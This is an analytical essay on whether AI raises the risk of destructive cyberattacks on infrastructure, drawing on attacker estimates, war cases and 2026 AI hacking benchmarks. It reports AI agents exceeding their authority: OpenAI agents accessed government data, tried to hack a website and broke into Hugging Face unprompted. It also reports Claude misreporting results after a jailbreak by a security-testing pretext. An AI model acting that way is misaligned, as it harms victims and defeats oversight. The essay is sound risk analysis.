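Large power transformers are the clearest case of slow repair. They connect power stations to long-distance lines and can weigh hundreds of tonnes. Manufacturers build them to order, and in recent years buyers have often had to wait two years or more. Most of the 5,261 transformers that Ida destroyed were presumably the small pole-mounted kind, which utilities keep in stock. Longer waits do not make large transformers easier to destroy by computer, but if an attack ruined ten of them and the grid had three suitable spares,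 the other seven sites would have to wait for manufacturers to build replacements, as they would after a storm.

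## Why capable attackers have held back

Relief valves, repair crews and substitutes limit the damage from an attack, but they do not explain why the governments with the best hackers have so rarely tried to do great damage.

A cyberattack causes serious harm only if the attacker is both able and willing to cause it. If the only attackers with enough skill are a few governments that have no motive to use it, the worst attacks won't occur, even if many vandals would like to carry them out. The historical record would then look the same as if such attacks were impossible, yet a single vandal who gained a government's skill, or a single government that changed its mind, could carry one out.

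### Who could, and who would

Halstead and Righetti estimated both quantities for a worm that destroys data on many computers. They sorted attackers into five classes by the resources each can put into an operation.

They estimated capability as the likelihood that a member of each class could, with a year's effort, write an elite exploit and build the rest of the worm. An elite exploit is their term for one that takes over widely used software remotely, with high privileges and without any action by the user. They estimated willingness as the chance that at least one member of the class would release such a worm in a given year if able to. They assumed for both estimates that AI stays at about its 2025 level.

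| Attacker | Resources for one operation | How many exist | Able | At least one willing | Able and willing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | Days, $1,000 | About 1 million | About 0% | 99% | About 0% |
| Professional hacker working alone | Weeks, $10,000 | 10,000–100,000 | 0.008% | 85% | 0.007% |
| Criminal or terrorist group | 10 people, months, $1 million | 100–1,000 | 2% | 4% | 0.08% |
| State such as North Korea or Iran | 100 people, a year, $10 million | 10–50 | 33% | 4% | 1.3% |
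| Top state (the US, China, Russia) | 1,000 people, years, $1 billion | About 5 | 95% | 3% | 2.9% |

"Able" is the product of their estimates for the two jobs, and the last column is "Able" multiplied by willingness. Willingness falls as capability rises, so no class of attacker scores high on both.

The multiplication is rough because it works only if everyone in a class is equally skilled, which Halstead and Righetti assume for simplicity. If skill varies, 0.008% of 100,000 professional hackers is eight people who could already build the worm, and an attack depends on whether any of them wants to build it.

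Halstead and Righetti also surveyed four cybersecurity experts and 13 forecasters with strong track records. Individual answers varied widely, but the median expert and the median forecaster agreed with Halstead and Righetti that at least one lone hacker would very probably release a destructive worm. Halstead and Righetti put the chance that at least one organised group would be willing at 4%, while the median expert put it at 60% and the median forecaster at 90%. The forecasters also rated these groups as more skilled than Halstead and Righetti did. The forecasters' median figures imply an 11% chance that such a group is both able and willing, about 140 times the chance implied by Halstead and Righetti's figures. If the forecasters are right, lack of skill has done more than restraint to keep criminals from releasing such worms.

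### When individuals released worms

Individuals used to release worms regularly, which is the best evidence that some are willing to launch destructive attacks. Halstead and Righetti count between four and nine major worms from 1998 to 2005 that individuals seem to have released for destructive reasons, or roughly one a year. ILOVEYOU, an email worm from 2000 that corrupted documents, infected about 50 million systems. One study that Halstead and Righetti cite estimates that it took two person-weeks of work.

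Individuals stopped launching highly damaging attacks mainly because it became harder, and nothing suggests that they became less willing to cause harm. Microsoft began filtering email and issuing regular patches in 2003. The next year it changed how Windows XP handled updates, which raised the share of users with current software from 5% to 90%.

People can release a worm without wanting to wipe the world's computers. Of the 17 worms that Halstead and Righetti examined, only four damaged data, and governments made two of those, WannaCry and NotPetya. Most of the others clogged networks, sent spam or knocked particular websites offline.

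A case from 2017 also suggests some restraint. That April, the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA). North Korea and Russia used some of them in WannaCry and NotPetya. An unknown developer built another worm, EternalRocks, from seven of the tools, but gave it no destructive payload and shut it down within weeks, after the press noticed it. No individual released anything like NotPetya while the tools were new. Halstead and Righetti infer that, even with the tools available, the remaining work was too hard for most people. The lack of such an attack could also mean that skilled people who want mass destruction are rarer than their 85% figure suggests.

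### What restrains states and criminals

Governments have several reasons not to release a destructive worm. One is fear of retaliation, which Lewis stressed in a 2020 commentary for CSIS. America's opponents cannot be sure of staying anonymous, and they risk being identified only to spy or apply pressure. GovAI's study of the power grid concludes that top states may already be capable of a $100 billion attack, but that the prospect of retaliation or escalation deters them outside active conflict.

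A worm can also hurt the country that releases it. Russia's NotPetya worm spread through Ukrainian accounting software to companies with offices in Ukraine, and many of its victims were Russian. Halstead and Righetti know of no worm that Russia has used since. An elite exploit is also valuable for spying, which other governments more or less tolerate. A government that uses one in a worm soon loses it, because people install the patch.

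A worm is a poor way for criminals to make money. WannaCry's bitcoin addresses received only about $250,000, partly because of mistakes in the code. North Korea made $81 million from one attack on Bangladesh's central bank. A worm also produces more victims than a gang can negotiate with, and it attracts police attention. Conficker, a 2008 worm, reached about 10 million systems, and the Ukrainian criminals behind it then found it "too hot to use". Russia rarely prosecutes its cybercriminals, but it arrested members of DarkSide, the group that attacked Colonial Pipeline, after the pipeline's shutdown became a diplomatic incident. BlackMatter, another ransomware group, avoided certain sectors to stay out of similar trouble.

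This restraint would weaken if a gang thought nobody could trace it, or if a government hired the gang and promised it protection. Lewis calls it a mystery that governments have not used skilled Russian-speaking criminals as mercenaries, and suggests that either the Russian state forbids it or the criminals are cautious.

Terrorist groups have less to fear from attention, since they usually want it. Halstead and Righetti found no major worm released by a terrorist group, and think a group that released one would probably have claimed credit. They are unsure whether any terrorist group had the necessary skill, even when worms were easy to write.

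### Restraint in wartime

War is a good test of whether restraint has limited cyberattacks, because a government already firing missiles at a country has little reason to avoid attacking that country's computers.

On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine, Russian hackers wiped tens of thousands of modems on a satellite network belonging to the American company Viasat. Customers in Ukraine and across Europe lost internet access, and a German manufacturer lost remote contact with 5,800 wind turbines, which kept generating power. Viasat shipped about 30,000 replacement modems.

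That April, Sandworm tried to cut power at Ukrainian high-voltage substations with a new version of its 2016 malware. Ukrainian defenders and the security company ESET stopped the attack. Officials said it could have left about two million people without electricity.

In December 2023, hackers disabled Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator. It had about 24 million customers, roughly a hundred times the number of people who lost power in the 2015 blackout. Ukraine's security service said the attackers had been inside the network since at least May and had wiped thousands of virtual servers. Air-raid warnings failed in some places, and many people bought SIM cards from rival companies. Kyivstar restored all its services in about eight days.

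Johansmeyer wrote in *Is the Fear of Cyberwar Worse Than Cyberwar Itself?* (2023), a month before the Kyivstar attack, that cyber operations had brought neither side significant strategic gains. He estimated that the war had put $200–300 million of cyber insurance in dispute, compared with a forecast loss of $26 billion for the industry. The Kyivstar attack makes the record look less mild, but still far from catastrophic.

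Restraint cannot explain why these attacks did so little lasting damage, because Russia plainly wanted to do more. Ukraine had years of practice at defending itself against cyberattacks, and it had help from foreign companies. Russia also had an alternative to hacking. From October 2022 it attacked the Ukrainian grid with missiles and drones, which caused much longer blackouts than its hackers ever had. Missiles also took less preparation, since they needed a set of coordinates rather than the seven months or more of access that the Kyivstar attack took.

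Restraint may explain why Russia did not launch a second attack like NotPetya. A worm released in Ukraine could have spread to NATO countries, which Russia was trying to keep out of the war. Halstead and Righetti consider this explanation, but note that Russia may instead have lacked a suitable exploit or preferred to save one for spying.

Iran is a harder case. After the United States and Israel attacked it on 28 February 2026, Iranian-linked hackers wiped tens of thousands of devices at Stryker, an American medical technology company. They also interfered with American infrastructure, but the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told Congress in November that the effects had mostly been limited and local (The Jerusalem Post's *Homeland Security chief*).

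Aybars Tuncdogan, who teaches information security at King's College London, argues in an article for the Modern War Institute that restraint explains only part of this. The war was unpopular in America, and a cyberattack that killed Americans could have built support for heavier bombing. But Iran's hackers also achieved little in Israel, where a cyberattack would not have been an escalation because Iran was already firing missiles at it. Tuncdogan thinks Iran had not gained enough access to networks before the war. Hackers who start after a war begins face defenders who are already on alert.

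Others emphasise wartime damage to Iran's capabilities. CU Times' *Iranian hacking groups go dark during US Israeli military strikes* (2026) points to the country's internet blackout. In CSIS's *Demystifying Iranian Cyber Operations in the U.S.-Iran Conflict*, Nikita Shah says the blackout cut traffic to 1% of normal and that air strikes may have destroyed equipment and killed cyber commanders. Shah also notes that missiles are quicker and easier to use than destructive malware. The blackout is consistent with the lack of activity in the first weeks, but Tuncdogan's account better explains why Iranian activity grew over the following months and still had little strategic effect.

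One incident counts against the idea that Iran was being careful with American lives. According to a Ukrainian news report, *Хакери, що пов'язані з Іраном, порушують роботу американських постачальників води та енергії* (Сизов, 2026), the FBI found that Iranian hackers had changed the controllers at one infrastructure operator so that critical alarms and shutdowns no longer worked. Equipment could then have become dangerous without the staff knowing, so the hackers were either willing to risk deaths or did not understand the plant.

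The United States and Israel had prepared for years, and they used their access to Iranian systems mostly to support their bombers. American cyber operations disrupted communications at the start of the war, but Uren (2026), in *The Four Hour Cyber War on Iran*, argues that such effects are possible only for a short time once fighting begins. According to Tuncdogan, access to Iranian cameras reportedly helped to locate targets. Even attackers with excellent access seem to have valued it more for information than for destruction. Iran may have made the same choice. BYU NSSA's *Why Iran Hasn't Hacked a Nuclear Reactor* suggests that Iran would rather know where the next strikes will land.

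### Volt Typhoon: a weapon or a foothold

Neither war shows what a top state could do to a rival's infrastructure after years of preparation. China may be making such preparations. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) reports that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, has been breaking into energy, water, transport and communications organisations in Guam and the mainland United States since mid-2021. There is no public evidence that it has disrupted any of them.

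In May 2023 Microsoft had "medium confidence" that Volt Typhoon was preparing to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis. By February 2024 American agencies had "high confidence", in an advisory quoted by Lawfare, that the group was positioning itself on IT networks so that it could reach and disrupt operational technology (OT). They said its choice of targets did not fit ordinary spying. An American crackdown failed to stop the group. *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Energy Department facilities and utilities are among those affected. *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) reports that the group has entered hundreds of infrastructure networks.

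China may be capable of highly damaging cyberattacks but choosing not to launch them. Singleton (2024) told Congress that Volt Typhoon reflects a strategy of penetrating networks in peacetime to prepare for war. If so, damage has stayed limited partly because the great powers have been at peace, and a war over Taiwan could lead to more destructive attacks.

The other reading is that China has only a foothold, which is far short of the ability to cause large-scale damage. Dataminr's *Forecasting Typhoons Volt Typhoon Next Steps* points out that no cyberattack is known to have destroyed or disabled infrastructure on a large scale. The agencies described intruders on IT networks who still had to reach the OT, and the attackers in Poland reached the controllers without causing a blackout. China may also gain something from access that it never uses. Kallberg argues in *Cyber Warfare 101* that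 leverage comes from an enemy's uncertainty about what a cyber force can do. Outsiders would therefore have trouble telling a bluff from a real capability.

Access to hundreds of networks makes scattered disruption in a war quite likely. It is weaker evidence that China could cause a blackout lasting weeks, which would take detailed knowledge of many sites. The group seems to be collecting some of that knowledge. Dragos found that the group had spent more than 300 days in the network of a small Massachusetts utility and had taken data on operating procedures and the layout of the grid.

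### If the unrestrained gain skill

To the extent that restraint explains the record, AI matters most when it gives skill to people who would not hold back. Under Halstead and Righetti's estimates, if AI raised the top states' chance of being able to build a destructive worm from 95% to 100%, the yearly chance of an attack by one of them would rise by only 0.15 percentage points. If AI raised the figure for lone professional hackers from 0.008% to a hypothetical 10%, the chance of an attack by one of them would rise by about 8.5 points.

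Hardly anybody wants mass destruction, but the estimates already allow for this. If people decide independently, an 85% chance that at least one professional hacker is willing corresponds to an average of about two willing people a year, or between one in 5,000 and one in 50,000 if there are 10,000 to 100,000 professionals. The rarity of this motive is a stronger objection to the step from a worm to a catastrophe, since few of the old worm writers seem to have wanted anything like $100 billion in damage.

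But an attacker can cause a catastrophe without meaning to. NotPetya and Conficker both spread further than their makers intended. Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who found WannaCry's kill switch, suspects from the errors in its code that it escaped before it was finished. An inexperienced attacker with an AI-written worm may be even worse at predicting where it will spread.

An AI system might also attack without orders, for example because breaking into other computers helps it complete a task. In September 2026, Nextgov reported that OpenAI agents had accessed data from the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and had tried to hack an Education Department website.

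Deterrence works on attackers who have something to lose and who fear discovery. A government cannot jail an AI system, and the system has no country to retaliate against. The government can punish the developer, which gives the developer a reason to test and contain its systems, but that threat does not restrain a system already acting outside the developer's control. Such a system might still avoid conspicuous damage if discovery would lead people to shut it down. Whether it would do so depends on its goals, and the history of human attackers provides very little evidence about those.

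## What AI has done in attacks and in tests so far

If AI gives skill to people who would not hold back, the main question is how much. Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much more an attacker can do with an AI system than without one. They can estimate it by giving AI models hacking tasks or by studying real attacks, although investigators often have to infer how an attacker used AI. Within about a year, the best models went from failing at expert work in tests to finishing much of it. Real attacks known to have involved AI have so far done little damage.

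### Writing exploits

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but at first gave it only to selected companies, largely because it was very good at writing exploits. One experiment tested whether a model could turn flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs code from web pages, into working exploits. The previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found the flaws itself but succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment, and got partway on another 29 attempts.

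These figures count successful attempts, so the 181 exploits may involve far fewer than 181 flaws. Mozilla had already fixed all these flaws in the next version of Firefox. The exploits worked on the JavaScript engine alone, so a real attacker would still have had to get past the browser's other defences.

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's results on two benchmarks led by university researchers. ExploitBench consists of 41 patched flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, with V8's standard defences switched on. Mythos Preview gained full control of the engine's process for 21 of the flaws. No other model did so for any flaw in the same setup, though one did for two flaws with proprietary software guiding it. ExploitGym has 898 patched flaws, some in the Linux operating system, and gives the model two hours for each. With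 security defences switched off, Mythos Preview exploited 157 and Opus 4.6 exploited 15.

In both benchmarks, the testers tell the model where the flaw is. A browser exploit also normally needs someone to open a web page, so it is not the kind of elite exploit that would suit a fast worm.

The evidence for a sudden jump in AI's ability to find new flaws is weaker. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April 2026, when Mythos Preview came out, and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million worth of free use to companies looking for flaws, and they may have found more only because they searched harder. In curl, a heavily audited code library that people had already scanned with other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor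 flaw and raised four false alarms.

Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. That estimate mostly reflects exploit writing. Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, was only modestly better. On a test of complete attacks, it succeeded in 36.7% of runs, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8.

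By autumn, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. It scored 39.0% on a version with flaws from the previous three months. The newer flaws may be harder, but the training data may also have included descriptions of the older ones, sometimes with an exploit. The lower score is therefore probably the better guide to how Astra would do against software in use now. On ExploitGym, Astra scored 42.4%, compared with about 17% for Mythos Preview (157 successes), though the testing conditions may have differed.

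A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability if it can build working zero-day exploits for many hardened real-world systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s Astra becomes its first AI model with critical hacking abilities* reports that OpenAI said in September 2026 that Astra was its first model to meet this threshold.

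*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the testing company Irregular, is slightly more reassuring. It reports that the model succeeded in every simulated network attack but could not break into fully hardened targets. The two assessments may be compatible, because "hardened" has no standard meaning and a target can be well protected without being fully hardened. Irregular also found that Astra was barely better at evading detection than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scoring 52% compared with 51%. Evading detection matters for large attacks because intruders have less time to prepare damage if defenders notice them early.

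### Attacking simulated networks

Writing an exploit is one step in an attack. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests whether models can carry out all the steps in sequence. Its simpler tests are short puzzles in which a model must break into a system and retrieve hidden text. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level puzzles. Before April 2025, no model could solve any of them.

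AISI also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to take over from start to finish. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes the first two, The Last Ones and Cooling Tower. The Last Ones is a company network that takes 32 steps to take over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Cooling Tower is an industrial control system that takes seven steps.

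| Range | Model | Runs in which it finished |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (company network) | Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial system) | Mythos Preview, first version tested | None |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (better-protected network) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
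| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Every completed run |

With only ten attempts, the rise from three successes to six could be chance. The average number of completed steps is more informative. The first version of Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, and Opus 4.6 completed 16. The failure on Cooling Tower also revealed little about industrial skills, because the model got stuck in the IT part of the network. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May 2026 that the newer version got through.

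The first two ranges are easy targets because the model starts with access to the network, nobody is defending the network, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. AISI built Zero Energy to be harder, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both Astra models had found a way through without human help. AISI has not yet published a result for a Claude model on this range.

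AISI tested the Astra models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the results show what someone could do with a stolen copy or after finding a way around the safeguards. The models should refuse an ordinary customer who asks for the same attack. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advised AISI on the harder ranges, still thought the result serious enough to publish a response, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

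AISI tracks progress by estimating the longest task a model can finish with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would take. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, this was 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, going from 16 minutes to eight hours would take almost two years. But by May 2026, Mythos Preview was finishing all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more, every time. The exact current rate is uncertain because six tasks is a small sample and AISI had few human timings for them.

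Models also completed more steps on the ranges when AISI let them run for longer, and their performance was still improving at the largest budget AISI tried. An attacker who can pay for longer runs can therefore get more out of the same model.

Hobbyists and criminals may have to wait for the best abilities to reach open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer monitoring them. In 2025, open-weight models were six to ten months behind the best models on AISI's cyber tests. AISI later found a smaller gap, but its comparison covered progress only up to February 2026, and it warned that open-weight models might not match Mythos Preview's jump in ability. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models as good as Mythos Preview to be widely available within six to 12 months.

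### Industrial systems: plans and laboratory tests

Frenos, which sells security products for industrial systems, tested whether AI models could plan attacks on such systems. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) describes the study, released in October 2026. Frenos gave ten models information about possible targets, such as the software that monitors water treatment, and asked them to work out the steps to a particular goal. It ran nearly 17,000 tests, including 2,520 attempts at a complete attack plan.

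Three models produced a successful plan in about 90% of attempts. Results for the others were much lower:

| Models | Successful complete plans |
|---|---|
| Best three | About 90% |
| Three that Frenos considered to be at the frontier | 17.9–31.9% |
| Best foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Best American open-weight model | 5.2% |

If Frenos divided the attempts equally, each model had 252, far too many for chance to explain such differences. The differences are hard to interpret, though, because Frenos did not name the models. A frontier model that scored 20% may be a poor planner, or it may have refused most of the requests. The best open-weight model scored 36.2%, so none of the top three can have been open-weight. The developers of the best planners can therefore still watch for misuse and cut off users.

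Frenos has a commercial interest in alarming results, but its method could also have led it to underestimate the models. Its co-founder Harry Thomas said the researchers used fairly simple software to guide the models, and that better software could have raised the scores.

The more important limitation is that the models wrote plans but did not carry them out. A plan can look correct and still fail because of a detail of the equipment, as Sandworm's commands did in Kyiv in 2016. Frenos also gave the models the information about the targets, and the difficulty of getting such knowledge about a particular site is one reason physical attacks have been so hard.

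In another test, AI agents did carry out attacks. Booz Allen, a consulting firm that also sells security services, ran the agents in an isolated laboratory with industrial equipment. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the agents, which were unfamiliar with the systems, met every objective in eight scenarios and adapted when something blocked them. Starting from a compromised device at the edge of the network, they reached the control network in just over 16 minutes.

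This is stronger evidence than a plan, because the agents had to learn the systems as they went and made the equipment physically move. The attackers in Poland had spent eleven days exploring the smaller heat plant. But moving equipment is much easier than breaking it, and a laboratory is simpler than a real plant.

One test accidentally destroyed some of the hardware involved. Researchers at the security company Forescout used Claude to adapt an exploit for one industrial controller to another model from the same maker, according to OECD's *AI-Assisted Exploit Development Destroys Industrial Hardware in PLC Security Test* (2026). The researchers had to give Claude a lot of guidance, but it did some of the work of adapting the attack to different equipment. That work is part of what makes an attack hard to repeat at many sites.

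The security company Kaspersky reviewed about 40 attacks on industrial organisations from the second quarter of 2026, and only a handful reached the equipment, according to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026). The results of those attacks depended on whether the attacker understood the equipment. One intruder who understood it destroyed the refrigeration compressors of an Israeli food producer, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system.

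### Real attacks with a known AI role

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The hackers got Claude to help by presenting the work as legitimate security testing. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in at only a few decision points in each operation. Claude also reported false results, such as passwords that did not work.

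The group got into only a small number of its targets. The known harm is stolen information, and Anthropic put no dollar figure on it. PwC's *The dawn of AI-orchestrated cyberattacks* judged that the attack was not technically novel. The attack was new in how little human labour it took. Outsiders cannot check the 80–90% figure because Anthropic has the records of what Claude did.

Over the following winter, attackers used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models against a water utility in the Monterrey area of Mexico. They seriously compromised the utility's IT and then tried to reach its OT, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos*. TeckNexus' *AI-Assisted OT Attacks* reports that Claude, without being told to look for industrial systems, recognised a server that gave access to them and recommended it as a priority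 target. Claude then tried lists of likely passwords, but none worked. Dragos found no evidence that the attackers had breached the OT.

This case is a small example of real uplift, because hackers who knew nothing about water systems might not have noticed the server on their own. But a password that was not on Claude's lists was enough to keep them out.

The American water attacks of summer 2026 reached more places. The Center for AI Safety reports that attackers hit more than 100 water facilities in July, 30 of them in Minnesota. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, so this is roughly 0.2% of them. *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (Sabin, 2026) reports that attackers changed the water pressure in some towns, and that officials told residents to boil their water as a precaution. The known disruption was limited, and those accounts report no deaths.

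AI's known role in this case was writing code. On 19 August the NSA, the FBI and other agencies warned that unidentified attackers were using AI-generated scripts against a common series of Siemens industrial controllers. The attackers disguised the scripts as monitoring tools and looked for controllers exposed to the internet (Greig, 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*). The same type of device played a key part in the water attacks, but this does not prove that the attackers used an AI-written script at all 100 facilities.

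Markus Mueller of the security company Nozomi Networks told Sabin that attackers might once have needed to buy such a controller or study its manuals before they could target it. AI now saves them much of that effort. Other experts Sabin interviewed agreed that AI had mainly made existing weaknesses quicker and easier to exploit, and had not fundamentally changed how people break into these systems. Their view fits the evidence, since a controller that anyone can reach over the internet was already a weak target.

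Chinese state-sponsored hackers can launch more than twice as many attacks with AI as before, according to the Center for AI Safety's summary of a Bloomberg report. Taiwanese researchers found that these hackers mostly use DeepSeek, a Chinese model that is less capable than the best American models but cheaper and less likely to refuse. Some groups have also succeeded with Claude Code and ChatGPT. Damage may rise by less than the number of attacks if the additional targets are less valuable or the additional attempts fail more often.

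CISA has seen enough such activity to publish a guide to defending against AI hacking frameworks, programs that let a language model operate hacking tools. Industrial Cyber Brief's *CISA warns AI hacking frameworks are speeding up attacks* (2026) says the incidents involved federal agencies, state and local governments and infrastructure operators, but gives no figure for the harm. The tools look for known flaws and badly configured systems, so ordinary patching still helps.

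In 2026 OpenAI's own agents also broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to.

### Supermarket refrigeration, October and November 2026

The attacks on European supermarkets did more visible damage than most of these, but neither of the two main news accounts mentions AI. An attack hit about 700 French supermarkets in October, and similar attacks followed in Sweden, Belgium, Luxembourg, Estonia and Ireland on 2 November.

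ABC News' *Freezers at supermarkets in several European countries hit by apparent cyberattacks* (2026) reports that one Swedish shop found its fridges and freezers set to 50°C. The Delhaize chain had problems in several dozen shops, mostly in Belgium. Problems also affected 15 of Carrefour's more than 700 Belgian shops and six Coop shops in Sweden. In Estonia, technicians responded within minutes and prevented significant damage.

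The French attacks seem to have targeted old systems. *European countries hit by supermarket freezer cyberattacks* (Cole, 2026) reports that 13 SuperValu shops in Ireland threw food away, and that the owner said one specific model of refrigeration was affected. If many shops had the same equipment, the attackers would not have needed AI to adapt their method.

According to Cole, the November attacks ruined food worth millions of euros. Even €10 million would be about a thousandth of the $10 billion threshold for a major attack. The shops could also restock quickly because Delhaize's distribution centres and deliveries were working normally.

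Without information about the attackers' tools, these attacks provide no evidence about whether AI makes attackers more capable. They show that an attack can hit many physical sites in several countries at once with no known help from AI. Counting every such attack as a result of AI would exaggerate AI's effect, although an attacker could have used AI without leaving a sign of it.

### Extortion

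Criminals have the most obvious reason to automate attacks, because each additional victim can bring in more money. But the Financial Times reported in November 2026 that the security company Orange Cyberdefense had tracked about 7,500 extortion cases in nine months of the year and found none that AI had run automatically.

This is the best evidence against the idea that AI has already taken over cybercrime. If investigators could always recognise an automated attack, finding none in 7,500 typical cases would put the true share below about 0.04%, again dividing three by the number of observations. But they may miss some, because they can study the victim's network and the ransom note but seldom the attacker's computer, and an AI agent may use the same tools as a human hacker.

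The finding is also consistent with criminals using AI as an assistant. A gang might use a model to write deceptive emails, fix the gang's code or sort through stolen files, while people choose the victims and negotiate the ransom. Orange Cyberdefense would be right not to count this as an attack run by AI, but the gang could still attack more victims with the same staff.

A rise in the number of victims would not show how much AI is helping attackers. Orange Cyberdefense's *Security Navigator 2026 reveals cybercrime is industrializing* (2025) found that the number of extortion victims had tripled since 2020, but AI models were of little use for hacking for most of that period. According to AISI, even the best models could barely do beginner-level tasks in early 2024.

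Criminals may also have had little need for full automation. Lewis argues that the best gangs already succeed so often that better tools would add little to their income. For at least part of 2026, Anthropic let only selected organisations use Mythos Preview, so most gangs had to use weaker models than the one that did so well in the tests.

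## Whether speed, scale and parallelism remove the limits

AI could strengthen attackers in three ways, and each affects different limits:

- speed: each step of an attack takes less time
- scale: the same money or labour covers more targets
- parallelism: many targets fail at the same moment

Suppose a team needs a year to prepare an attack on one power plant. With greater speed, it may need only a month. If each attack also becomes cheaper, the team can afford greater scale and attack 100 plants, perhaps over several years. Only parallelism lets it shut down all 100 on the same morning. *Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025) includes "scale" in its list of what AI offers in cyber operations, but uses the word to mean multitasking beyond human capacity, which combines scale with parallelism. The distinction matters because 100 attacks in one day can do far more damage than 100 attacks over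 a decade.

Attackers can already hit several targets at once without AI. Worms do this across many machines, and in 2015 human hackers opened breakers at three Ukrainian electricity companies within half an hour. But a worm does much the same thing on every machine, and tailoring an attack to each target has needed people to work on each one. AI agents could do that work on many targets at once.

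### Expertise and time per target

Sophisticated cyberattacks take months of planning and thousands of hours of labour, which Withers sees as one reason they played a modest role in Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Human experts are scarce and take years to train, but anyone with a capable model and enough computing power can run more copies of it, which weakens the limit that expertise sets. Alspach (2026), in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats*, reports that security experts already see this happening with industrial systems, which used to take so much skill and effort to attack that many hackers left them alone.

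An agent has to collect the facts about a particular plant from that plant's own files and equipment, and running more copies of a model does not supply them. Harry Thomas of Frenos, the company that tested AI attack plans, told Sabin that AI could collect these facts quietly once inside a network, without a human hacker's time constraints.

What attackers learn about one plant may also be more useful at another than it once was. Cyber Daily quotes Robert Lee, the head of Dragos, as saying that the digital parts of very different industrial machines now have a lot in common. Pipedream, a set of hacking tools that became public in 2022, was the first he had seen that attackers could reuse across industries to cause disruption, or destruction "if the physics allowed it", a condition that AI does not change.

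Faster work cannot make preparation shorter than the time spent waiting. In a hypothetical 12-month operation, study and programming take ten months, and waiting, for instance for an employee to log in, takes two. If AI did the study and programming 100 times faster, the operation would still take 2.1 months, which is less than six times as fast overall. But an attacker with enough AI agents could prepare attacks on 100 sites in parallel and have them all ready in the same 2.1 months.

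Speed also helps attackers keep many intrusions secret until the last one is ready. Suppose defenders have a 1% chance each month of discovering any given intrusion, and one discovery exposes them all. An attacker who has to stay hidden at 100 sites for a year has about a 1 in 170,000 chance of succeeding. If a month is enough, the chance is 37%.

Real attackers may do better or worse than this. Volt Typhoon is still inside many American networks after being discovered, so one discovery does not always expose everything. But agents that work fast may be easier to notice, and Irregular found GPT-6 Astra barely better than its predecessor at evading detection.

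### Protection, manual work and motives

A mechanical relief valve opens at the same pressure however fast, cheap or widespread the attack is. Scale can still help the attacker, because some plants will have faulty protection. If 1% do, an attacker who hits one plant has a 1% chance of finding such a fault, while one who hits 1,000 will find about ten. Attacking more plants therefore makes the worst outcome more severe, even though the typical plant is no easier to damage. Sabin notes that unexpected traffic and commands can disrupt industrial systems, so failed attempts can do harm too.

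Attacking many sites at once weakens manual fallback when those sites share the same staff. For example, if an electricity company has 60 field workers and needs two at each substation, it can run 30 substations by hand, but not 300. By contrast, if every water company can operate its own valves by hand, the number of companies under attack makes little difference to any one of them.

The effect on restraint is harder to predict. A government that fears retaliation has more to fear if it hits a thousand sites at once. Criminals were held back partly because a worm produced more victims than a gang could negotiate with. AI agents could conduct thousands of negotiations, although so many victims would still attract the police. Cheaper attacks also bring in people with less to lose. Speed is another problem. Withers warns that fully automated attacks would leave people less able to stop a conflict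 from escalating.

| Limit | Speed | Scale | Parallelism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Little effect | Weakens it | Weakens it |
| Time per target | Weakens it, except for unavoidable waits | Weakens it | Weakens it, because waits overlap |
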